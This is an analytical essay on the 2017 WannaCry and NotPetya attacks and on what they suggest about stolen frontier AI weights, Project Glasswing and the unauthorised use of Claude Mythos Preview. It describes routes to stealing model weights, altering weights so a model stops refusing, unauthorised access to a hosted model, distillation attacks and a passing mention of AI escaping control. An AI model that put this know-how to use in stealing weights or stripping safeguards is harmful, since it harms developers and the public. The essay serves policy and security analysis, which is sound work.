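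One PC can account for many of the contacts in the log. WannaCry checks the address each time it starts, so a PC infected before the registration makes a new contact whenever someone restarts it. An unpatched PC that WannaCry enters after the registration also makes a contact, but the program then stops without installing itself. Because the PC is still unpatched, an infected machine that cannot reach the address may break into it again and cause another contact.

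Counting internet addresses instead of contacts doesn't solve the problem, because a company with 1,000 PCs may use a single public address, while a home laptop may get a new one every few days. The Washington Times (2017) reported that BitSight, which rates companies' security, found that 67 percent of 160,000 infected computers ran Windows 7 without the latest updates. According to The Express Tribune, BitSight attributed another 15 percent to Windows 10, although WannaCry's exploit could not break into that system. Healthy Windows 10 machines may have shared addresses with infected older ones.

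Contact counts can leave wide uncertainty about the number of infected machines. One organisation had a single infection on 18 May and had made nearly 150,000 contacts by 25 May. Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 of its machines were infected, and possibly as many as 150,000. In July, one American cloud provider accounted for 6 million contacts in two days. Some of the later contacts came about because WannaCry reached new computers set up from old copies of Windows before the updates had finished installing.

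Contacts also outnumber averted infections. The switch could save the files on a given PC only once, however often the worm came back. Some contacts came from machines whose files WannaCry had encrypted before the domain was registered, so there was little left to save. The switch also inflated the count by keeping victims unaware of the worm. Without a ransom note to prompt someone to unplug the PC and reinstall Windows, it stayed on the network and could make another contact the next day.

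In May, Kryptos Logic estimated that the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the registration, and that WannaCry had since entered another 2 to 3 million without harming them. In June, Neino testified that 1 to 2 million had been disrupted before the registration and that the switch had protected 10 to 15 million or more. He based the first figure on the worm's speed in sampled data, but did not explain why it was so much higher than the one in the company's own report. The May estimates deserve more trust because the company described its assumptions in detail, though they still rest on guesses, such as how often people restart their computers.

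The company's December report put the possible cost without the switch at tens of billions of dollars. The company had found at least 250 organisations worth over $1 billion each that had made more than 1,000 contacts, and it compared them with companies that NotPetya had damaged. It did not publish the calculation and had an obvious interest in its own switch looking important. The estimate also depends on how long the worm would have continued. If Hutchins had not registered the address, another researcher would probably have done so within hours or days. That delay could still have been very costly, since the infections had spread across the world in a single working day, but less costly than having no switch.

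### Firewalls, antivirus software and backups

Firewalls did much to keep WannaCry out. Without them, V in the worm model would have included nearly every unpatched office PC in the world, rather than the few hundred thousand that Rapid7's figures suggest, and the worm would have doubled far more often in its first hours. But a single gap could let WannaCry in, as happened at the 34 infected NHS trusts.

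These defences did less against NotPetya, which arrived as an update to a program its victims already trusted. Barriers inside a company's network were more useful. WPP had never fully joined its systems together, and it lost far less than Maersk, which had not carried out a planned redesign of its network. The two companies differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test, but NCC Group's imitation of NotPetya also spread much faster on a badly configured network.

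Antivirus software could stop WannaCry on some unpatched machines. AV-Comparatives' *Proactive protection against the WannaCry ransomware (not the exploit)* describes a test on vulnerable Windows 7 machines with antivirus definitions from before 12 May. The testers ran WannaCry without an internet connection, so the kill switch could not stop it. Products from Avast, Bitdefender, Kaspersky and several other companies protected the machine, while those from McAfee and Fortinet did not. The testers started the ransomware directly, so the test doesn't show whether any of the products would have blocked EternalBlue. But it suggests that the patch figures overstate how many machines WannaCry could have encrypted. Kryptos Logic reached a similar conclusion from the machines still contacting the kill switch in late May. Most antivirus products blocked WannaCry by then, so these machines probably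 had no antivirus software or an outdated version.

Backups limited what victims lost, though nobody has measured by how much. The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic* suggests that the attackers made so little money because they mostly hit large organisations, which often have backups or keep their data on central servers. That is plausible, but victims also had little reason to pay once they heard that paying rarely worked. Maersk's case is better evidence, because having no backups of its domain controllers could have delayed its recovery by several weeks.

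### The attackers' choices and mistakes

The kill switch was a lucky result of mistakes by WannaCry's makers. Maor Hizkiev, an engineer at the security company Datto, said in IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* that their biggest mistake was to launch the attack without owning the kill switch's web address. If they had registered it and left it unanswered, the worm would have been harder to stop. He also criticised them for not protecting the program against analysis, and thought that simple precautions would have delayed researchers by at least a day. WannaCry would then have spread through Friday in the Americas and into Saturday in Asia.

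WannaCry was also an unreliable worm. Kryptos Logic found that it stopped trying an address after five failed attempts and stopped scanning for new targets after 24 hours unless somebody restarted the machine. It failed on Windows XP, which probably saved many computers in hospitals and factories from encryption, since three-quarters of the XP machines in Avast's scans were vulnerable.

The people who later altered the worm could have done more harm. Kryptos Logic pointed out that the second and third versions still had kill switches, although whoever changed the kill-switch address could just as easily have removed the check for it. The company suspected that the people who made the changes wanted researchers to find the new addresses.

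NotPetya's makers limited the damage by how they chose to spread it. The malware moved within companies and between connected ones, but it did not try random addresses across the internet as WannaCry did. This was due more to the attackers' aims than to anyone's defences. If it had tried random addresses, it could have entered any organisation with one exposed, unpatched machine and then used stolen passwords to take over the patched ones behind it. It would have found many ways in, since tens of thousands of the machines that Erez's scanner checked were still vulnerable in early July. Neither the patch nor any kill switch would have stopped it once it was inside.

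### Whether containment bought time for the patch

Containment had failed by the time either attack began, but it had arguably delayed the leak long enough for Microsoft to write a patch. The Shadow Brokers published their firewall tools on 13 August 2016 and the Windows tools on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft released its patch on 14 March. If the group had published everything in August, EternalBlue would have been a zero-day, and criminals could have built a worm against practically every Windows 7 machine in the world. Kryptos Logic called this perhaps the most frightening possibility. Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, credited the NSA's warning and Microsoft's patch with having "prevented a true disaster".

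The eight months between August 2016 and April 2017 were valuable, but containment had little to do with it. As far as anyone can tell, the Shadow Brokers already had the tools and chose when to release them, even after Martin's arrest. The delay protected people only because the NSA used it to warn Microsoft, a step towards adaptation. If the agency had kept quiet and hoped to recover the files, Windows users would have been just as exposed in April as in August.

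The case for containment is stronger for the years before the theft, when the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself and nobody built a worm with it. But because of that secrecy, Microsoft had no patch ready in August 2016, and Windows users had weeks rather than years to install one before WannaCry. Containment therefore delayed the harm but left more machines vulnerable when it failed. It would be misleading to credit containment with the eight months after August 2016 without also counting the earlier years of secrecy against it.

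### How far patching explains each outcome

The kill switch did most to limit WannaCry's damage on 12 May, and patching then kept the damage limited. The worm was spreading fast when Hutchins activated the switch by registering its web address, and more than half of Windows 7 PCs were still vulnerable that week. Security experts agreed that organisations that had patched every computer were immune, The Express Tribune reported. Because the patch was already available, others could install it once the attack made the news, which protected their machines whether or not the switch stayed online. Qualys's customers patched most of their remaining machines within about two weeks, while attackers were trying to knock the switch's address off the internet.

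The claim is much weaker for NotPetya. Installing MS17-010 everywhere would have closed one of its routes to administrator rights, and some companies probably escaped the worst because they had installed it. If Microsoft had never released the patch, NotPetya could have taken full control of almost any older Windows machine it reached. But because NotPetya spread mostly by using valid passwords, a company could patch nearly everything and still lose its whole network. Fewer administrator logins, more barriers within the network and separate backups would have helped Maersk more than patching its last few machines. A lucky power cut also helped Maersk recover.

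## Access to frontier AI models and the speed of patching, 2024 to 2026

Windows users had a patch before WannaCry because Microsoft learned of the flaw before criminals had the exploit. By 2026, AI models could find such flaws and write exploits for them, so how much warning defenders got depended partly on who could use the best models and on how quickly software makers and owners fixed the flaws the models found.

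### How outsiders can get a model's abilities

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI models of its time. Its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts while training it on huge amounts of data. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, under half a cent for about 750 words by RAND's estimate. Like exploits, weights are files that a thief can copy. To use them, the thief also needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in calculations, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

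News reports often call any unwanted access to a model a leak, although the developer's options afterwards depend on what the outsiders obtained.

| Event | What outsiders get | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A copy of the model | Protect later models, but not disable the copy |
| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Answers from a model the developer controls | Close the route or switch the model off |
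| Imitation | A new model trained on the original's answers | Block the accounts collecting answers, but not recall the new model |
| Open release | A copy that anyone may download | Release a safer version, but not recall the copies |

People who use a hosted model such as Anthropic's Claude send requests over the internet and never receive the weights, so Anthropic can see how they use it and cut off their access. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic can also block individual requests. In October 2026 it published tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the ordinary version stopped every attempt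 at the first prompt. A version for approved attack testers stopped none and completed 34 of 50, the same number as with no safeguards. Someone running stolen weights could leave out any separate program that screens requests.

Imitation, or distillation, copies some of a model's abilities without a break-in, but doesn't obtain its weights. The imitator sends the model a great many questions and trains another model to give similar answers, which is a little like Buckeye rebuilding the NSA's tools from recorded attacks. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

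Other developers publish their weights deliberately. Users can run the model on their own hardware, adapt it, and remove its safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". But defenders benefit from open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open models to investigate because closed models misclassified their questions as an attack.

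### How thieves might copy the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to gain access to a company's model weights, the vast majority of which attackers had already used against other targets. An attacker might bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired, or exploit software that nobody had updated, as WannaCry did. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND cited US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, as evidence that heavy spending on security does not prevent serious breaches.

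The experts rated each method from 1 to 5 for five grades of attacker, the strongest of which was a state operation with immense resources. The rating reflects the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only commonly available security. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A method with a low rating may still succeed if many groups try it. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

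These ratings are judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The ratings do not measure how well any particular frontier developer protects its weights today. RAND concluded in 2024 that if AI continued to improve quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

RAND expected the weights of frontier models to take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two hours and 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than nine days. Most staff don't need to read the weights directly, so a company can let them use the model through software that makes copying difficult.

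However, a company that sells access to a model has to keep it online, so it cannot isolate the weights as Trenchant isolated its exploits. Even with that isolation, a Trenchant executive carried the exploits out on a portable drive. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights by late November 2026. RAND counted at least one earlier case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In October 2026, intruders entered customer accounts at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. They reached some partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, but the article does not indicate that these were frontier models.

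The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that victims and governments never revealed the vast majority of the advanced state attacks the experts knew of. Symantec, for example, reported Buckeye's use of NSA tools only three years after it began.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. The company planned to give selected organisations access so they could fix their software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

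*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives more details from Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

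The reports describe people using a hosted model, and there is no public evidence that they copied its weights, although the headline said "leaked". Anthropic could therefore still shut them out, but it had to notice the misuse first. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so being able to shut them out had not helped for two weeks.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but this was a guess. His estimate that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access has more support. Each new organisation could help fix more software but also gave outsiders another possible way in.

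### What frontier models can do, and how far open models lag

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the mistake. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The makers of all three programs had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

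Anthropic was describing its own product, but others reported similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A longer or more thorough search could explain part of that increase.

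In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though his short post included no comparison. Anthropic accepted that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, but maintained that they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit them as well.

How long open models take to catch up matters because a developer cannot control who uses a model once it has published the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, told users that Kimi K3, its strongest open model, still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, CBS News reported. It also claimed that Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Developers can choose comparisons that favor their models, but the result suggests that open models are close behind in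 some kinds of programming. It doesn't measure how far they lag in hacking, which is a different task from rebuilding a program.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to get software flaws fixed before models like Mythos became widely available. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

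Anthropic said that by 22 May the project had found more than 10,000 flaws that it rated high or critical. In October it reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that this figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches and says the data came from 33 organisations. Dividing patches by flaws would be misleading, because many organisations that reported flaws did not report patches.

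Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May the model had produced 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but judged only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent.

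Part of the reason was that many reports were recent. Finders customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos. But many maintainers are volunteers who were already overwhelmed by poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that found flaws in their own code could fix them faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

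The open-source backlog then grew. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes by 2 November. Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since his September count.

Garrity called this a staggering failure, but comparing the 217 patched flaws with all 37,966 findings makes the project look worse than it was. Most of the findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't heard about. The 217 patched flaws are about 4 percent of the roughly 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic had verified by October. The ledger may also omit some fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's own dashboard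 listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger had 202. Even 421 would be only 8 percent of the verified flaws, so the main criticism, that few flaws were patched, still holds.

He also found that Claude overrated how dangerous the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic had started letting projects receive findings that no human had checked, which saved its reviewers time but gave the maintainers more to sort through.

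Attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity credited to Anthropic. He took this as evidence against the claim that AI had made hacking far more dangerous. It does show that most of these flaws were not immediately useful to attackers, but attackers never use most flaws, whoever finds them. Todd cites a VulnCheck report that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, roughly the usual rate. Garrity's count also excludes flaws that attackers found with their own models and kept secret, and any dangerous flaw that Glasswing got fixed in time would count as unexploited.

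In June, when it expanded the project, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and deploying the fixes. Maintainers may still object to being sent more work than they can handle, but delaying the reports leaves users exposed if somebody else finds the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, has already seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and a different researcher later found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November.

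### How quickly attackers and owners act

In some tests, AI models had already reduced to hours the time needed to build an exploit from a patch. By November 2026 Google had found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a new patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). One operation doesn't establish how fast attackers usually are, but it shows that this can happen in real break-ins as well as in tests.

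Two other cases from that month show how little time defenders can have. A flaw in OpenSSH let attackers log in to some computers with any sufficiently long password. Hackaday covered it in one weekly column and reported attacks in the next. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix, down from the two weeks it generally allowed for new flaws when it started its catalogue. Suspected Chinese spies had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter, software for managing servers, for more than two months before its maker, Broadcom, released a patch.

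Java4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java software, shows how much longer owners can take to install fixes than vendors take to release them. Researchers published the flaw on 17 November because news of it had leaked, and the developers released fixes that afternoon. But owners had to find and replace every copy of Java, including those packed inside other applications, and common scanning tools did not detect the flaw, Hackaday explained. Owners could use a setting to turn off the faulty code until they updated. Attackers had to adapt their exploit to each application, so it was much harder to reuse than EternalBlue.

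Administrators had far more fixes to test in late 2026. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday reported that Microsoft credited AI for the October increase. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one update, which makes it hard for administrators to leave out a single fix that breaks a hospital's software.

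Few of these flaws lead to attacks. Roughly 95,000 were registered in 2026 by mid-November, and about 200 of them, or one in 475, had entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Hackaday sensibly recommended fixing those first, but flaws are listed only after they have been exploited, so this doesn't protect the first victims.

AI may also speed up patching. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, began letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers had finished checking them. AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, according to work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News, but an administrator who fears an attack that day might accept the risk.

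### Equipment that cannot be patched

Faster patching doesn't help protect a device whose maker has stopped releasing patches. In November 2026 SonicWall told customers still using its Gen 6 firewalls to replace them immediately and stop using them where their networks meet the internet. The old firewall may still work, and a small clinic may not have budgeted for a new one. Attackers can also reach the firewall directly from the internet, unlike an old PC inside the network. Some connected devices stay in use for 20 years, much longer than most software makers provide updates.

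Microsoft has extended support for Windows 10 and will provide free updates until October 2027, which gives owners of PCs that cannot run a newer version more time to replace them.

Old exploits keep working on machines that miss such updates. In November 2026 intruders added malicious code to software from Optimizely, a company that helps websites test different versions of their pages. The code reached the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. Hackaday reported that the code sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to the Coruna and DarkSword exploit kits, which attack versions of Apple's software from 2018 to 2023. Apple had almost three years earlier fixed the flaws that Coruna used against iOS 17.2, but criminals evidently still expected to find enough outdated devices to make the attack worthwhile.

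## What the 2017 attacks suggest about a stolen AI model

By late November 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that thieves had taken the weights of a leading closed model. The NSA's lost exploits are a much better documented case of what happens after thieves copy dangerous software, and they support a fairly hopeful argument about a stolen model. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall the copies.
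2. Other people can soon put a copy to use.
3. A patch ends the danger for everyone who installs it.
4. Victims recover, even from an attack as bad as NotPetya.

EternalBlue roughly fits all four premises. If a model did too, its theft would do serious damage for a while, and then people would adapt, as Windows users did. But the premises about copying and using the software apply to a model much better than the ones about patches and recovery.

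Several writers cite the 2017 leak as a warning. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives it as an example of a state surveillance agency losing its own tools. Nolan (2026) makes the same point in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, while discussing who should control models that can hack. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) uses EternalBlue to show how one unpatched flaw in common software can cause a worldwide crisis.

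### Whether anyone can recall a copy

Published weights clearly fit the first premise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. Removal stops many casual users, but determined people can still get the model from someone who kept a copy. When GitHub removed the Shadow Brokers' page in August 2016, the effect was much the same.

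A thief who keeps the weights private is less dangerous in some ways. Fewer people can misuse the model, and police may be able to seize the copy, as the US government did with the files that Martin and Pho had taken home. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the authorities might stop weights from spreading beyond a small group. But they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Even an honest developer might be unable to prove that it had deleted a model, because training leaves copies on many chips and saved versions from many stages.

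Private theft is also worse for defenders because they may not know about it. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, since publishing the weights would give its rivals the same advantage. But secrecy may only delay publication. The Coruna iPhone exploits reached three sets of attackers within a year. Defenders can use the delay only if they learn of the theft.

A thief could also use a model to help build a stronger one, which nobody could do with EternalBlue. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a foreign state steals a model whose American developer had paused to work on safeguards. The state continues development without safeguards and either loses control of what it builds or uses it to attack other countries. The scenario makes the strong assumption that the model speeds up AI research about tenfold. If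 something like that were true, the fact that a stolen copy falls behind newer models would be less reassuring.

### How soon a thief could use it

Criminals were using the leaked NSA tools for ransomware within two days, and the tools ran on an ordinary PC. Running a frontier model takes much more hardware, though far less than training it. Barnett writes that training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips, while a few can run the finished model. He puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would take at least 13 chips to hold if each has 80 gigabytes of memory. A government or a well-funded gang could get that many chips, but many of the people who downloaded FuzzBunch could not.

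The thief's hardware limits how many searches for flaws the model can run at once, but not how many machines the resulting exploits can infect. Once the model has written a good exploit, the thief can put it in a worm that, like WannaCry, runs on its victims' computers.

Using stolen weights also takes more skill than following FuzzBunch's prompts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do with AI. The least skilled can only type requests into an existing service. Others can run a model on their own machines, and more advanced ones can connect it to other software so that it carries out long tasks. Experts can change the weights, for instance so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. A thief may need an expert for this, but only once, because anyone can copy the altered weights.

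Developers can try to limit what thieves could unlock by removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later. It might work for parts of biology, but it is harder for hacking, because repairing insecure code requires knowledge of how attackers would exploit it. Thieves might also take a model before its developer has finished adding safeguards. A prepared group could probably have a stolen model working within days or weeks, though this is a guess.

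### Whether patching could keep up

Installing the MS17-010 patch on a machine made EternalBlue useless against it. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, regard this as normal for cyber weapons, which work well only until defenders learn about them and patch. The skill to make new weapons lasts, and it has been so expensive that mainly states could afford it. A stolen model would give its thief some of that skill. When Microsoft patched one flaw, the thief could have the model look for another.

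But defenders could search the same software with the same model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a search has an 80 percent chance of finding each one. If the defenders search once and fix everything they find, about 20 flaws remain, and the thief's search finds about 16 of those. If they search three times first, an average of 0.8 flaws remain (100 × 0.2^3). Repeated searches would probably do less well in practice, because a flaw that the model misses once is likely to be hard for it to find. That flaw would also be hard for the thief's copy to find, so the defenders would still be in a good position.

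This works only if someone fixes the flaws. By the autumn of 2026, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had verified through Project Glasswing. If the defenders in the example search once, find 80 flaws and fix 4 percent of them, about 97 flaws remain, and the thief finds about 77 of those.

Oesch and colleagues tested a simple version of this arms race on a simulated network. They trained an attacking program, trained a defending program against it, and then kept retraining each against the latest version of the other. Each side could adapt to the other's improvements this way. But a hospital with one overworked administrator would not be able to update its defences after every change in the attacker, as the simulated defender did. The researchers worry about organisations without the money or knowledge to keep up, and about attacks that arrive too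 fast for anyone to keep up. They also thought a single AI agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away. That estimate now looks too long for hacking, since Claude Mythos Preview completed two simulated attacks from start to finish a year later.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, is more encouraging. It argues that AI lets unskilled attackers exploit existing weaknesses on a much larger scale but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". If this is right, careful organisations still have a good chance of keeping them out. In 2017, however, being careful would have meant patching every machine and leaving no administrator logins where NotPetya could steal them. Maersk and many NHS trusts fell well short of that.

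Defenders might also remove many flaws at once. *Software is infrastructure* argues for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof that the Windows file-sharing service never writes past the end of a buffer would have ruled out EternalBlue's main error and any similar one in the same code. But a proof covers only the properties someone has specified, so this one would not have stopped NotPetya from logging in with a stolen password.

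### Harm that nobody can undo

Maersk rebuilt its servers and PCs in ten days. It had up to 600 people working at a recovery centre in Britain, and one of its domain controllers had survived by luck. If an attacker hit hundreds of companies of that size in the same week, they might not all find enough engineers to help them. Some of the harm in 2017 may also have been permanent, for instance to patients whose urgent cancer referrals were delayed.

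The fourth premise fails completely for a deadly pathogen, because no backup can restore the people it kills. Frontier models are general, so one that is good at finding software flaws may also be good at biology. A thief would get all of the model's abilities and could remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

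But advice from a model isn't enough to make a weapon. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at each step, such as by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. They can also stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. But they have to do much of this before an attack, whereas many organisations could still install the MS17-010 patch on the weekend after WannaCry appeared.

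### Adaptation buffers and resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes making better use of what she calls adaptation buffers. A buffer is the time between the first sign that frontier models will have some dangerous ability and the point at which almost anyone can get it. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

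Buffers end because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government could watch the few developers with the most advanced models, but if it wanted to keep a fixed ability from everyone, such as the ability to hack a power grid, it would have to watch more and smaller developers every year. Toner thinks this would become ineffective and oppressive. She would accept modest delays in releasing models, and wants governments and companies to spend the extra time on defence.

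Windows users had 59 days to install MS17-010 before WannaCry, yet more than half of Windows 7 PCs were still vulnerable when the worm arrived. Defenders may have longer to prepare for models like Mythos. Emanuel Salmona, head of the security company Nagomi, told Nolan that Anthropic's own people expected Mythos's abilities to be broadly available in six to 18 months. But defenders would have to fix thousands of flaws in that time, whereas Windows users had to install one update.

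A theft could end the buffer overnight, which is a serious problem for Toner's plan. Her proposal partly allows for this, because she supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and guarding the weights is one such effort. Also, if the thief keeps the weights private, society loses time to prepare only against that thief. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and she doesn't offer her strategy as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

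The buffer may also be shorter than it looks. Nolan reports that the security company AISLE got small open models to detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised with Mythos, but AISLE had given them the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan says that finding the right piece among millions of lines is a large part of the work. A stolen Mythos would therefore still be valuable to attackers, but less so if they can build a system that feeds a whole program to a small model piece by piece.

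Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on history to argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and people responded with better operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, not with restrictions on computers. Fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of odd inputs, have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download one, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is risky to rely on keeping models from spreading, because a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the effort.

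One objection is that hospitals were still badly prepared in 2017, after many years of worms. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at risk, and they doubt the US government's ability to organise the necessary work. But they estimate that restricting releases would gain a few months at most, so governments would have to do the work anyway. This is a persuasive argument against limiting which models companies may release. It is a weaker argument against protecting weights from theft, because that protection takes nothing away from legitimate users and requires only a few companies to act.

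Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan cite the Shadow Brokers. The case gives both proposals some support, since patching protected many people, but it also shows that some organisations do little until an attack is in the news.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures by which steps on the path to harm they affect. First somebody develops a dangerous ability, then it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Changing which abilities exist or who gets them affects the early steps. Adaptation affects the later ones, by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, or remedying its effects. Their examples include election manipulation and attacks on power grids, but the scheme also fits WannaCry.

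| Step | What happened | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | Containment: guarding the tools, finding the thief |
| Use | The Lazarus Group built a worm with it | Avoidance: threats of punishment, identity checks where criminals exchange ransom money |
| Initial harm | WannaCry encrypted hospital files | Defence: patches, firewalls, antivirus software, the kill switch |
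| Wider effects | Patients lost appointments | Remedy: backups, treatment at other hospitals, insurance |

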